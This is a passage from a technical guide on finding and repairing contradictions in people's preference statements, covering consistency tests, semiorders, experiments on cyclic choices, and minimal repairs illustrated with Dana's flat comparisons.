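This is a worst-case result, and many sets of statements are much easier to test. *CP-nets* proves that a CP-net is consistent if the arrows between its features form no cycle and its tables contain only strict rankings. The proof constructs an order by choosing a feature that doesn't depend on any other and ranking all outcomes with its best value above all those with its next-best value, and so on. It then does the same with the remaining features inside each group. For example, if Dana prefers the centre and has a preference about gardens that depends on the location, the program can put all central flats first and then rank by garden within each location.

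Checking the dependencies takes very little time because there is only one point per feature. The tables must not contradict themselves, but missing entries are acceptable because the program can fill them in either way. Ties are also acceptable if the tied values lead to the same preferences about every feature that depends on them. The tie between having and not having a garden failed this condition because Dana's preferred location depended on whether there was a garden.

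The graph can also be small if the order only has to cover flats on the market. For 200 flats, a program has 19,900 pairs to check, however many features describe them. This restriction also removes some cycles. If every flat in the outskirts has a garden, BO drops out of Dana's four-step cycle, leaving GO ≻ GC ≻ BC. But the general statements still conflict, and the cycle returns as soon as somebody advertises a flat in the outskirts without a garden.

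For harder cases, the program CRISNER (Santhanam, Basu and Honavar, 2015) gives the statements to a model checker, a tool that engineers use to search the possible states of a system. The model checker expands only the parts of the induced graph it needs, so CRISNER doesn't have to build the graph in advance. If the statements are inconsistent, CRISNER returns the sequence of preference statements that proves it. It accepts CP-theories as well as CP-nets.

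The statements along a cycle may include some that the contradiction doesn't need, because one general statement can supply several arrows. Before showing the cycle to a person, the program should leave out each statement in turn and discard it if the remaining ones are still inconsistent.

### When the assumed model causes the conflict

So far, we have assumed only that the person's preferences form a preorder. Recommender systems often assume more, because users won't answer enough questions to determine an order from comparisons alone. In a lexicographic model, the person ranks some criteria by importance, compares options on the first, and uses each later one only to break ties. In a hierarchical model, several criteria can share a level, and the person compares the options' combined scores (here, sums) at each level before moving to the next. A weighted-sum model multiplies an option's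 score on each criterion by a weight of zero or more and adds up the weighted scores.

These assumptions let a program infer more from each statement. *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models* (Wilson, George and O'Sullivan, 2024) gives an example with three options and three costs. Option X costs 0, 2 and 1, Y costs 2, 0 and 0, and Z costs 1, 2 and 0. If the user says that X is better than Y, a program that assumes only a total preorder can infer nothing about Z. Under a lexicographic model, the first cost must be the most important, because X is worse than Y on the other two, so the program can infer that X ≻ Z ≻ Y.

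The same inference makes more sets of statements inconsistent. Wilson and colleagues show that a statement follows from a consistent set exactly when adding its negation makes the set inconsistent. If the user now adds that Y is at least as good as Z, the arrows X ⇒ Y → Z contain no cycle, but no lexicographic model fits the statements.

*Towards Fast Algorithms for the Preference Consistency Problem Based on Hierarchical Models* (George, Wilson and O'Sullivan, 2024) rates three desserts by the percentage of the recommended daily intake each contains, where lower is better.

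| | Apple pie | Chocolate cake | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Sugar | 23 | 23 | 16 |
| Fat | 20 | 17 | 24 |

The next table applies each model to several sets of statements. P, K and I stand for the pie, the cake and the ice cream, and D is a doughnut with more calories, sugar and fat than the pie.

| Statements | Lexicographic | Hierarchical | Weighted sum | Any total preorder |
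|---|---|---|---|---|
| I ≻ P, K ≽ P | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| P ≽ K, K ≻ I | no | fits | fits | fits |
| P ≻ K, K ≻ I | no | no | fits | fits |
| D ≻ P | no | no | no | fits |
| P ≻ K, K ≽ I, I ≽ P | no | no | no | no |

In the second row, no criterion can come first, because the ice cream beats the cake on calories and sugar, and the cake beats the pie on fat. Adding calories and fat works, because the pie and the cake both score 30 and the ice cream scores 35. In the third row, the pie has to be strictly better than the cake, and sugar can't break their tie. Weighting calories at 1 and fat at ½ still works, giving the pie 20, the cake 21.5 and the ice cream 23. The table follows a general pattern that George and colleagues report, in which statements that fit a lexicographic model also fit a hierarchical one, and those that fit a hierarchical model also fit a weighted sum.

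The fourth row is consistent. The person likes doughnuts, probably for their taste, which isn't among the criteria. Only the last row contains a cycle.

A stronger model can make the test easier or harder. For lexicographic models, a program can start with an empty list and keep adding any criterion that doesn't oppose a statement still tied on the criteria already listed. The statements are consistent if the finished list satisfies all the strict ones. This takes time proportional to the number of criteria times the number of statements. If two criteria can share a level, the problem becomes NP-complete. George and colleagues wrote two recursive algorithms for this case, which ran faster on artificial data than a standard optimisation program.

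Assumptions about time can have the same effect. Caradonna and Chambers consider a person who would rather have an apple tomorrow than a banana in two days, and an apple in two days than a banana tomorrow. If delaying both fruits equally never changes a preference, this person must also prefer an apple today to a banana today. Preferring the banana today would therefore violate the assumption, even though the three statements compare six different options and contain no cycle.

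A program that assumes one of these models and finds a conflict should run the plain cycle test on the same statements before telling the person they have contradicted themselves. If the statements pass, the person has nothing to correct, and the program needs a weaker model or another criterion.

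## Finding the cause of a conflict and whether a weaker order fits

The cycle test shows that no total preorder satisfies all of Dana's statements about Ash, Birch and Cedar, but it doesn't identify the cause of the conflict. The same formulas could result from a misread sentence, a careless answer or a considered opinion, and the right response differs in each case.

| Cause | Typical sign | Formal response |
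|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The formula is stronger than the wording | Correct the formula |
| Slip | The person answers differently when they soon meet the same question again | Treat the answer as unreliable |
| Difference too small to notice | The cycle runs through ties or near-ties | Use an order with a threshold |
| Shifting criteria | The person gives a different reason for each comparison | Record the criterion or circumstances with the comparison |
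| Change of mind | Answers agree within a period but not between periods | Date the statements and test each period separately |
| Cyclic preference | The cycle returns whenever the person answers again | Keep the cycle and give up transitivity |

A program should check for mistranslation first, because it can compare the formulas with the stored wording without asking Dana. The other causes concern Dana, and the program can't tell them apart using the formulas alone.

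### Slips and changes of mind

A slip is an answer that doesn't match the person's own preference at the time, for example because they misread the question or pressed the wrong button. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, separated slips from changes of mind by asking every question twice in each of 30 sessions. The method assumes that preferences stay fixed within a short session. If a person slips with probability e, their two answers in one session differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability

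2e(1 − e)

An error rate of 10% produces reversals 18% of the time. A higher reversal rate between sessions suggests that the person changed their mind.

The error rate also predicts how many cycles slips will create. Suppose a person's real order is X ≻ Y ≻ Z and they slip with probability e on each pair. Their answers form a cycle if only the answer about X and Z is wrong, or if only that answer is right. The probabilities of these cases, e(1 − e)² and e²(1 − e), add up to e(1 − e), which is half the reversal rate. Someone who reverses 18% of their answers should produce a cycle in about 9% of triples, even if their preferences are transitive. Someone who answers at random does so in 25% of triples.

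Of Birnbaum's 22 participants, 14 showed evidence of changing their preferences during the study. For 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart. A conflict between a statement from March and one from June is therefore weaker evidence of a cyclic preference than a conflict within one conversation.

### Differences too small to notice

Dana may have found Birch and Cedar about equally good, and Cedar and Ash about equally good, but noticed that Ash was better than Birch. R. Duncan Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to describe preferences of this kind. In a semiorder, every option has a score u, and only differences of at least a fixed threshold count. With the threshold set to 1:

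- X ≻ Y means u(X) − u(Y) ≥ 1.
- X ≽ Y means u(Y) − u(X) < 1, so X is not noticeably worse than Y.

Under these definitions ≽ is no longer transitive, and Dana's statements become consistent. They all hold if Birch scores 0, Cedar 0.5 and Ash 1. Ash is a full threshold above Birch, so s1 holds. Birch is only 0.5 below Cedar, and Cedar only 0.5 below Ash, so s2 and s3 also hold.

To test a longer list of statements, a program can treat each one as a limit on the difference between two scores. Computer scientists call such limits difference constraints, and a standard method solves them:

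1. For each statement X ≻ Y, draw an arrow from X to Y with length −1, because u(Y) can be at most u(X) − 1.
2. For each statement X ≽ Y, draw an arrow from X to Y with a length slightly below 1, because u(Y) must be less than u(X) + 1. With n options, 1 − 1/n is close enough to 1.
3. Start every option at 0. Go through the arrows, and whenever Y's score is higher than X's score plus the length of the arrow, lower Y's score to that sum.
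4. Repeat step 3. If a whole round changes nothing, the scores satisfy every statement. If a score still changes in round n, some cycle has a negative total length and no semiorder fits.

For Dana's flats, weak arrows have length ⅔. The program lowers Birch to −1 and Cedar to −⅓, and leaves Ash at 0. Adding 1 to each score gives Ash 1, Cedar ⅔ and Birch 0. (With Ash at 1 and Birch at 0, any score for Cedar between them works.)

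Each strict arrow subtracts 1 from a cycle's length and each weak arrow adds almost 1, so the total is negative exactly when the cycle has at least as many strict arrows as weak ones. Dana's cycle has one strict arrow and two weak ones, so it passes. If Dana had said that Birch was clearly better than Cedar, the cycle would have two strict arrows and one weak one, and no semiorder would fit.

The same rule explains two conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that are necessary and sufficient for a complete relation on a finite set to be a semiorder. The first is that if W ≻ X and X ≻ Y, then every option Z satisfies W ≻ Z or Z ≻ Y. The second is that if W ≻ X and Y ≻ Z, then W ≻ Z or Y ≻ X. Violating either condition creates a cycle with two strict and two weak arrows.

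### Weaker orders than a semiorder

Some statements fit no semiorder but fit a weaker order. In an interval order, each option has a range of scores instead of a single score, and X ≻ Y means that all of X's range lies above Y's. In a quasi-transitive relation, strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be. An acyclic relation requires only that strict preferences never form a cycle. According to the encyclopedia, for finitely many options, an acyclic relation amounts to a relation with a threshold that can vary from pair to pair.

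The table covers complete relations and cycles with at least one strict arrow. It shows which of these cycles each order rules out. A weak arrow from X to Y means only that Y is not better than X. H and J are houseboats.

| Order | It rules out such a cycle if | Example that fits this order but none above it |
|---|---|---|
| Total preorder | always | A ≻ B ~ C |
| Semiorder | it has at least as many strict arrows as weak ones | Dana's statements |
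| Interval order | it has no two weak arrows in a row | A ≻ B ≻ C, and H ties with all three |
| Quasi-transitive | it has at most one weak arrow | A ≻ B and H ≻ J, and each flat ties with each houseboat |
| Acyclic | all its arrows are strict, or it has only two arrows | A ≻ B ≻ C, and A ties with C |

With the orders further down the table, the program finds fewer conflicts but can also infer less. In a total preorder, A ≻ B and B ≽ C imply A ≻ C. In a semiorder, an interval order or a quasi-transitive relation, they imply only A ≽ C. In an acyclic relation, they don't imply even A ≽ C, because C could be better than A while tying with B.

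A program can still use these relations to make a recommendation. If there are finitely many options and no strict cycle, there is at least one option that no other option beats. In Dana's semiorder, nothing beats Ash or Cedar, so the program can drop Birch, but it can't choose between the other two.

### Criteria that shift between comparisons

Thresholds can also produce cycles in which every step is strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1987 example by George Schumm in which a person compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. The person prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the balls of the other two colours seem equally attractive.

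Each colour on its own has the same pattern as Dana's flats. The scores below, again with a threshold of 1, reproduce all the person's judgements.

| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Box 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

On these scores the boxes are equally good overall. The person gets a strict cycle because in each comparison they ignore two half-point differences and count only the one full-point difference. None of the weaker orders above allows a strict cycle, but a program can store a separate semiorder for each colour without specifying how to combine them.

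In a more extreme case, Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, where each increase causes a negligible amount of extra pain. Every week they may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but they can never move down. Every step looks worth taking, yet at the highest settings they would give up all the money to return to 0.

Criteria can also shift because the person's circumstances change. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe a student who meets an adviser three times a week and always offers two of three meeting places. The adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. The adviser always picks the place nearer to that day's classroom, but the choices taken together look like a cycle.

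| Day | Meeting places, nearest first |
|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library, coffee shop, alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop, alumni centre, library |

Each day's ranking is transitive, so the cycle disappears if the program includes the context in each option's description, for example "the library on a Monday". Dana might similarly have been thinking about the commute when comparing Ash with Birch, and about visiting family when comparing Cedar with Ash.

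Redescribing the options by context is risky because it can remove any conflict. If every statement gets its own context, no two statements concern the same options, so none can conflict. A context therefore needs support from something other than the conflict it removes. The adviser's timetable meets this requirement because it exists independently of the choices and can be used to predict the next one.

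### How often people's choices form cycles

The best-known evidence of cyclic choices comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 lottery experiment. Each lottery paid a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing. In a later replication, lottery a paid $28 with probability 7/24, b paid $26.60 with probability 8/24, and so on to e, which paid $22.40 with probability 11/24.

Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances of winning were close, and the better chance when the chances were further apart. Someone who ignores differences in chance of up to 2/24 will choose a over b, b over d, and d over a. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

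As Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) recount in *Violations of transitive preference*, Tversky gave 18 students a pretest and kept the eight whose answers suggested a cycle. These students chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. Tversky reported that five of them had statistically significant cycles in their majority choices.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that majority choices can form a cycle even if the person has a transitive ranking on every occasion, as the adviser does. They propose a different test. If somebody ranks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, and on all those occasions a transitive person also ranks A over C. In general, any mixture of transitive strict rankings satisfies

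P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices give ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, so they satisfy the inequality. Only one of Tversky's eight students violated such inequalities by a statistically significant margin. Regenwetter and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 18 students without a pretest, using three sets of gambles. One student violated the inequalities significantly, in two of the sets.

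The number of cycles is a poor measure of inconsistency. For example, a person comparing 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, might always prefer the higher number except in one pair. Their preferences contain one cyclic triple if that pair is 0 and 2, but 100 if it is 0 and 101. In both cases, correcting one answer would remove every cycle.

Birnbaum argues that the new test can fail people whose preferences are transitive and pass people whose preferences often are not. Suppose a person always has the order A ≻ B ≻ C but answers by mistake on 10% of the questions about A and B, 10% of those about B and C, and 30% of those about A and C. The formula then gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so this person fails the test. A person can pass it despite having one cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle another third, and a transitive order only the rest of the time.

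In Birnbaum's own experiment, which used the repeated questions to estimate slips, 7 of the 22 people showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. The gambles made cycles likely for anyone who picks whichever gamble will probably pay more. In one example, each gamble has three equally likely prizes:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10, 10 or 10.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

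X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9.

Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications, with 116 people in total, including 26 whom the original researchers had screened out and never tested further. For 35% of the 116, the evidence strongly supported a model that predicts cycles in majority choices. For 23%, it supported one that also violates the inequalities of Regenwetter and colleagues. *Risky decision making*, however, reports that several replications did not reproduce the original pattern and that few people in them followed the predicted rule.

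Response times can also help separate noise from preference. People usually take longer over close choices and make more mistakes on them, so mistakes tend to be slow. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) infer a preference for x over y if, within every time limit, the person is at least as likely to have chosen x as y, and within at least one limit is more likely to have chosen x. They prove that this inference holds for any form of noise, provided closer choices are slower.

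They applied the method to two earlier lottery experiments, with 60 and 30 participants. Majority choices violated transitivity in 21% and 15% of the potential cycles. In 54% and 90% of these violations, every choice along the cycle was faster than the person's median response time, which is hard to explain by noise. The most frequent cycles came from people who accepted a series of small trade-offs between prize and probability but rejected the same trade-off when it was large.

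Researchers designed the options in these experiments to produce cycles, so cycles are probably less common in the statements a translator will see. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 people (91%) made transitive choices within every group of budget comparisons. Only 26 of them kept the same order across all the groups, so shifts between contexts were much more common than cycles within one. Most of Rubinstein's students violated transitivity at least once, but they made 36 comparisons, which gave them many more chances to do so.

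Asudeh, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Pareto-Optimal Object Finding by Pairwise Comparisons*, found even lower rates when people compared photographs and American cities on one criterion at a time. They counted elementary cycles, which pass through no option twice, and allowed at most one tie in each. The number of cycles was 2.9% of the number of question outcomes for photographs and 2.2% for cities. Comparing ten cities in pairs on three criteria takes 135 questions, so 2.2% means three cycles.

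However, each outcome combined several people's answers, so these figures don't measure how often one person's preferences are cyclic. Combining answers can create cycles as well as remove them. If three people rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority preference is cyclic.

### Whether a cyclic preference can be real, and whether it can be rational

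Davidson argued that transitivity is part of the meaning of "preferred to". If so, a person who seems to have a cyclic preference must have made a mistake, changed their mind or meant something else. But many meaningful relations are cyclic. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, whose rules form a cycle that is contradictory only if one assumes that "beats" is transitive.

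Numbers can represent preferences even if they are cyclic, so Davidson could not defend transitivity just by replying that people measure preferences with numbers, as they do length. In 1974, Wayne Shafer represented such preferences by assigning a number to each pair of options instead of each option. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain, v(x, y) is positive when the person prefers x to y, and v(y, x) is its negative. Transitive preferences are the special case in which v(x, y) can be the difference between two scores, u(x) − u(y).

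Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, split such numbers into a part that comes from scores and a circular part. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the circular part adds c to the preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A. These preferences then total 1 + c, 1 + c and c − 2, so they form a cycle only if c is greater than 2. A small circular part changes the strength of preferences without making them cyclic. The claim that cyclic preferences are impossible is hard to defend, since one can describe them precisely and some people's choices seem to fit the description.

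The money pump is an argument that cyclic preferences are irrational, not that they are impossible. The pump works only on someone who keeps paying, and a person who notices the pattern can refuse the next trade and lose nothing more. A defender of the argument can reply that this person is refusing an option they prefer at a price they would otherwise accept, so the cyclic preference no longer guides their choices.

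The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related argument that cyclic preferences can't guide choice. If A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, then whichever option a person takes, they prefer another. Critics reply that preferences can matter without guiding a choice. For example, a person can prefer one lottery result to another, although nobody can choose the result. Indifference doesn't guide choice either, and few people consider it irrational.

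Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels go further and argue that "better than" itself is not transitive, which would make some cyclic preferences permissible. Their examples start with a short period of agony and move through a series of pains, each slightly milder but much longer than the last, ending with a mild headache of enormous duration. Each pain seems worse than the one before it, yet the agony seems worse than the headache. Temkin explains this by arguing that the factors relevant to a comparison depend on which alternatives one is comparing, just as the relevant colours depend on which of Schumm's boxes one is comparing.

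One reply is to accept that the headache would be worse and distrust intuitions about durations nobody can imagine. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve reply instead that the series may never reach the headache. Even if every pain has a slightly milder counterpart that is worse when it lasts long enough, the reductions may have to become so small that no finite number of steps leads to a mild pain.

The philosophical question remains open, but these examples give little reason to suspect that Dana's preference is cyclic. They depend on long series of small trade-offs or on extreme durations, but Dana compared only three flats. A slip or an unnoticed difference more likely explains the cycle, unless it persists after Dana has seen it.

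### Reasoning with the contradiction left in

If a program does keep contradictory preferences, classical logic causes a further problem, because a contradiction implies every sentence. Consider a person who wants a painting in their office and also wants not to have it there. Read as preferences, these wishes lead to an absurd conclusion:

1. The person prefers having the painting to not having it.
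2. So either they prefer having the painting, or they prefer being ill to being well.
3. They also prefer not having the painting, so they don't prefer having it.
4. Step 3 rules out the first half of step 2, so they prefer being ill.

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply everything. One proposal for a paraconsistent preference logic rejects step 4, which uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule that infers Q from "P or Q" and "not P". The proposal treats the rule as invalid but reliable in ordinary cases, because it never fails when the preferences involved are consistent. Disjunctive syllogism is also invalid in Belnap–Dunn logic.

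Giving up this rule is a serious drawback because solvers use it constantly. Without it, a program also can't turn "I don't prefer A to B" into B ≽ A, as it can in a total preorder.

Another option is to reject step 3 and allow a person to both prefer and not prefer having the painting, but then "prefer" no longer means strict preference. Both approaches prevent absurd conclusions, but neither determines whether the person should hang the painting. Most translators will find it simpler to keep the contradictory sentences and draw no conclusions from the set until it is consistent.

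### When a weaker order explains a conflict

A weaker order explains a conflict if it also makes correct predictions about something else. In the semiorder for Dana's flats, Ash is at least one threshold above Birch, and the weak statements mean that Cedar can't be a full threshold below Ash or a full threshold above Birch. Cedar must therefore lie between them and tie with both, so Dana should say Cedar is hard to separate from either flat. A small discount on Cedar might not make it noticeably better than Ash, but a large enough one should.

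If Dana instead says that Cedar is obviously better than Ash, the threshold explanation is wrong, because s1 and s2 would require Cedar to be both less than one threshold above Birch and at least two thresholds above it. Adopting an acyclic relation would make the formulas consistent again, but only by removing the rule they violate. Unless Dana's other answers support that relation, there is no more reason to adopt it than to think Dana made a mistake.

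Weakening the order can also hide a mistake. Suppose Dana actually said "Elm is no worse than Ash", but the program recorded "Cedar" instead of "Elm". With a total preorder, the program reports a conflict, which gives someone a chance to find the wrong name. If the program uses a semiorder instead, it accepts all three statements, keeps Cedar on the shortlist and leaves Elm out of consideration.

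## Repairing a set by removing or weakening statements

If the translation of Dana's statements is right and Dana's other answers don't support a weaker order, at least one statement has to change before a program can rank the flats. Dropping any one of the three is enough, because the conflict depends on all of them. Weakening s1 from A ≻ B to A ≽ B also works.

| Repair | What remains | Total preorders that fit | Best flat |
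|---|---|---|---|
| Drop s1 | B ≽ C ≽ A | 4 | Birch, alone or tied |
| Drop s2 | C ≽ A ≻ B | 2 | Cedar, alone or tied with Ash |
| Drop s3 | A ≻ B ≽ C | 2 | Ash |
| Weaken s1 | A ≽ B ≽ C ≽ A | 1 | all three tie |

The recommended flat therefore depends on the choice of repair. The order in the last row is also one of the four in the first, so weakening s1 is a milder version of dropping it. Weakening s2 or s3 doesn't repair the set. Even if s2 meant only that Cedar is not better than Birch, the other two statements would still give C ≽ A ≻ B, which makes Cedar better than Birch.

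### Using confidence to choose

Suppose the program assigns a confidence of 0.9 to s1, 0.6 to s2 and 0.7 to s3, perhaps because Dana volunteered s1 and hesitated over s2. If it repairs the set by removing the statements with the lowest total confidence, it removes only s2. Cedar is then at least as good as Ash, and both are better than Birch.

The repair that removes the least confidence is not necessarily likely to be right. If the confidences are independent probabilities that each statement is true of Dana's preferences, the probability that only s2 is false is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.252. It is 0.162 for s3 alone, 0.042 for s1 alone and 0.154 for exactly two false statements. The three statements can't all be true, and they can't all be false either, since B ≽ A ≻ C ≻ B is also a cycle. The probabilities of the possible cases add up to 0.61, so the probability that s2 is the only false statement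 is 0.252 / 0.61, or about 41%. Dropping only s2 is the best single guess, but it is more likely than not to be the wrong repair.

Choosing the repair with the lowest total confidence can also give the wrong result when the alternatives drop different numbers of statements. Suppose the program can drop either one statement with confidence 0.9 or two with confidence 0.6 each. It drops the one, because 0.9 is less than 1.2. But the probability that the one is false and the two are true is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, while the probability of the reverse is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, four times as high. Giving each statement with confidence p a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)) avoids this mistake. The one statement then has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have a total weight of 0.81, so the program drops the two.

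Weakening a statement needs its own penalty, and nothing Dana has said determines it. If the penalty for weakening s1 is less than two thirds of the penalty for dropping it, it is below 0.6, so the program weakens s1 and all three flats tie.

### Finding the smallest removal

For longer lists, the closest standard problem is minimum feedback arc set, which is to find the smallest or lowest-weight set of arrows whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. For any ranking of the options, deleting the arrows that point backwards removes every cycle. Conversely, once a deletion has removed every cycle, some ranking makes all the remaining arrows point forwards. The lowest total weight that must be deleted therefore equals the lowest total weight of backward arrows across all rankings, as *Improved Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (2026) explains.

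This method needs a small change for preference statements, because a cycle of weak arrows is consistent. A standard program would delete one of A ≽ B, B ≽ C and C ≽ A, although a three-way tie satisfies them all. The program should search the total preorders for the one whose violated statements have the lowest combined weight. For Dana, C ≻ A ≻ B violates only s2, and no order has a combined violated weight below 0.6.

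Svensson notes that Richard Karp showed the problem of finding the smallest feedback arc set to be NP-complete. This means that a program can check a proposed deletion quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds the best one quickly in every case. *Upper bounds on minimum size of feedback arc set of directed multigraphs* (2024) cites a 2007 proof by Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo that the problem stays NP-hard when exactly one arrow joins each pair of options, as when a person has compared every pair without ties.

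Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in the worst case. For any ranking, either it or its reverse satisfies at least half of a list of strict statements. Researchers had shown that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, doing noticeably better is NP-hard even when some ranking satisfies nearly all of the statements. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that an OpenAI model has now proved this conjecture about the limits of approximation. It follows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee that the number of statements it removes is within any fixed multiple of the minimum.

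These results matter little for a single conversation. The program can repair each strongly connected component separately and skip those without a strict arrow. Five flats in one component have only 541 total preorders, so the program can try every preorder.

### What the possible repairs have in common

A program can avoid choosing among repairs by accepting only the conclusions that follow from all of them. It starts from the maximal consistent subsets, which are the consistent sets of statements that become inconsistent if one adds any other statement from the list. Dana's original statements have three such subsets: {s1, s2}, {s1, s3} and {s2, s3}. No comparison between Ash, Birch and Cedar follows from all three. If Dana has also said that Cedar is better than Elm, the program accepts that comparison, because it belongs to every maximal consistent subset.

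In *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts*, Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues (2025) distinguish three standards for drawing conclusions from a contradictory database. A conclusion can follow from every repair, from at least one repair, or from the facts that all repairs share. Suppose a person says both that Ash is better than Birch and that Birch is better than Ash. Each repair keeps one of these statements, so both repairs imply that the flats are not equally good. This conclusion does not follow from the shared facts, because the repairs share no statement. Requiring a conclusion to follow from only one repair is too weak for ranking flats, because it accepts both of the contradictory statements.

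In *Identifying and repairing inconsistencies in preference elicitation*, Adam and Destercke (2022) use these subsets to look for the cause of a conflict. They assume a person scores options by a weighted sum of criteria. In one example this assumption is wrong, and the answers split into two separate groups of about the same size. In another, three of six answers are wrong, and the answers form four overlapping subsets. The largest has four members, so it must include a wrong answer. Adam and Destercke conclude it is hard to locate individual errors this way, and suggest using the person's confidence in each answer to choose between subsets. Listing the subsets is NP-hard in general, but they give a fast approximate method.

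A program can also show the person several possible removals. *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues, 2002) presents a method for people who build a scoring model one judgement at a time. If a new judgement makes the model inconsistent, withdrawing it always works, because the earlier ones were consistent. The program then looks for the smallest set of older judgements whose removal would also work. It rules out that set and searches again, until it has found every minimal set up to a chosen size. In an example with eight constraints, the person can drop constraint 8, or keep it and drop {1, 2}, {2, 3} or {3, 4, 5, 6}.

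The list includes larger sets because a person may prefer to give up two unimportant judgements instead of one important one. Mousseau and colleagues illustrate this with an invented session about the bankruptcy risk of 39 firms. The user places one firm in the second-riskiest category, which conflicts with earlier judgements. The program finds that the user could resolve the conflict by removing the new judgement, an earlier judgement about another firm, or a comparison of two criteria. The user instead relaxes the new judgement to allow the firm to be in the second or third category.

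The user then wonders why the model never puts a different firm in the third category. The program adds that placement as a trial judgement and lists what would have to be removed to allow it. One listed item also appeared in the first conflict, which gives the user a reason to reconsider it.

### Removing cycles before applying transitivity

Removing a cycle is harder if a program has already added every preference that follows by transitivity. For Dana, s2 and s3 imply B ≽ A. If the program stores this consequence and then drops only s2, B ≽ A remains and still contradicts s1. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore recommend resolving cycles among the direct preferences before adding any that follow by transitivity.

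Bienvenu and colleagues consider preferences about which facts to keep. For example, a university database might list the same person as both an associate and a full professor. Users can write rules such as "prefer the newer fact" and "prefer the more reliable source", but these can produce cycles when the newer fact comes from the less reliable source. Users can also rank the rules by importance, and Bienvenu and colleagues compare four strategies that use this ranking to remove cycles.

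The table shows the strategies applied to Dana's statements. Statement s1 is at the most important level, s3 is at the next, and s2 and "Cedar is better than Elm" are both at the lowest.

| Strategy | Rule | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Going up | Add one level at a time, starting with the most important, and stop before the first level that creates a cycle | s1, s3 |
| Going down | Start with everything, and delete each level's arrows that lie on a cycle, least important level first, until no cycle is left | s1, s3, Elm |
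| Refined going up | Add one level at a time, but leave out only the arrows that would lie on a cycle | s1, s3, Elm |
| Grounded | Keep an arrow if every cycle through it contains a less important arrow, or another arrow that those already kept rule out | s1, s3, Elm |

If all the statements are equally important, none of the four strategies keeps s1, s2 or s3. All four run in polynomial time because they don't choose between equally important arrows on a cycle or look for the smallest removal.

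In experiments on artificial university data, going up often removed every preference. With all the rules at one level, it kept none of the 5,633 preferences in the smallest dataset, while going down kept 1,510. The results of going down and the grounded strategy never differed by more than 5%, and going down was usually much faster.

### Weakening strict statements

If a program only turns strict statements into weak ones, the smallest repair is unique and can be found in linear time. Weakening an arrow doesn't remove it, so the strongly connected components stay the same. Every strict arrow inside a component lies on a cycle, and a cycle is inconsistent as long as it contains a strict arrow. The program therefore has to weaken exactly the strict arrows that start and end in the same component.

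Weakening has the drawback of tying all the options in the component. Suppose someone compares all 45 pairs of ten flats and makes one mistake, putting the worst flat above the best. Dropping this answer restores the correct ranking. Keeping it would mean dropping at least eight others, because each of the eight flats in between gives a separate chain of preferences from the best flat to the worst. Weakening would change all 45 answers and make the ten flats equally good.

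A program can combine weakening with removal, and George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, give conditions that such a combination should meet. They designed these for several people who disagree, each of whom is consistent. A set of statements is a middle ground if:

1. it is consistent and rules out at least one order.
2. it is equivalent to everyone's statements taken together, whenever those are consistent.
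3. each of its statements is consistent with each single statement that anyone made.
4. each of its statements follows from what at least one person said.
5. no logically stronger set meets the first four conditions.

George and Ozaki give an example in which two people disagree about whom to save from a car accident. The first would save one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs, and the second would do the opposite. The suggested compromise removes the dogs and weakens the comparison, so that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children. The first person's statement implies this if saving more is never worse. The second person can accept it because they may have chosen the other group for its dogs.

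A middle ground doesn't always exist. If one person finds Ash better than Birch and another finds Birch better than Ash, every comparison that follows from one statement contradicts the other. Calling the flats equally good contradicts both. There can also be several middle grounds, and any two that aren't equivalent contradict each other. George and Ozaki prove that if everybody's preferences fit lexicographic models, a program can test in polynomial time whether a middle ground exists.

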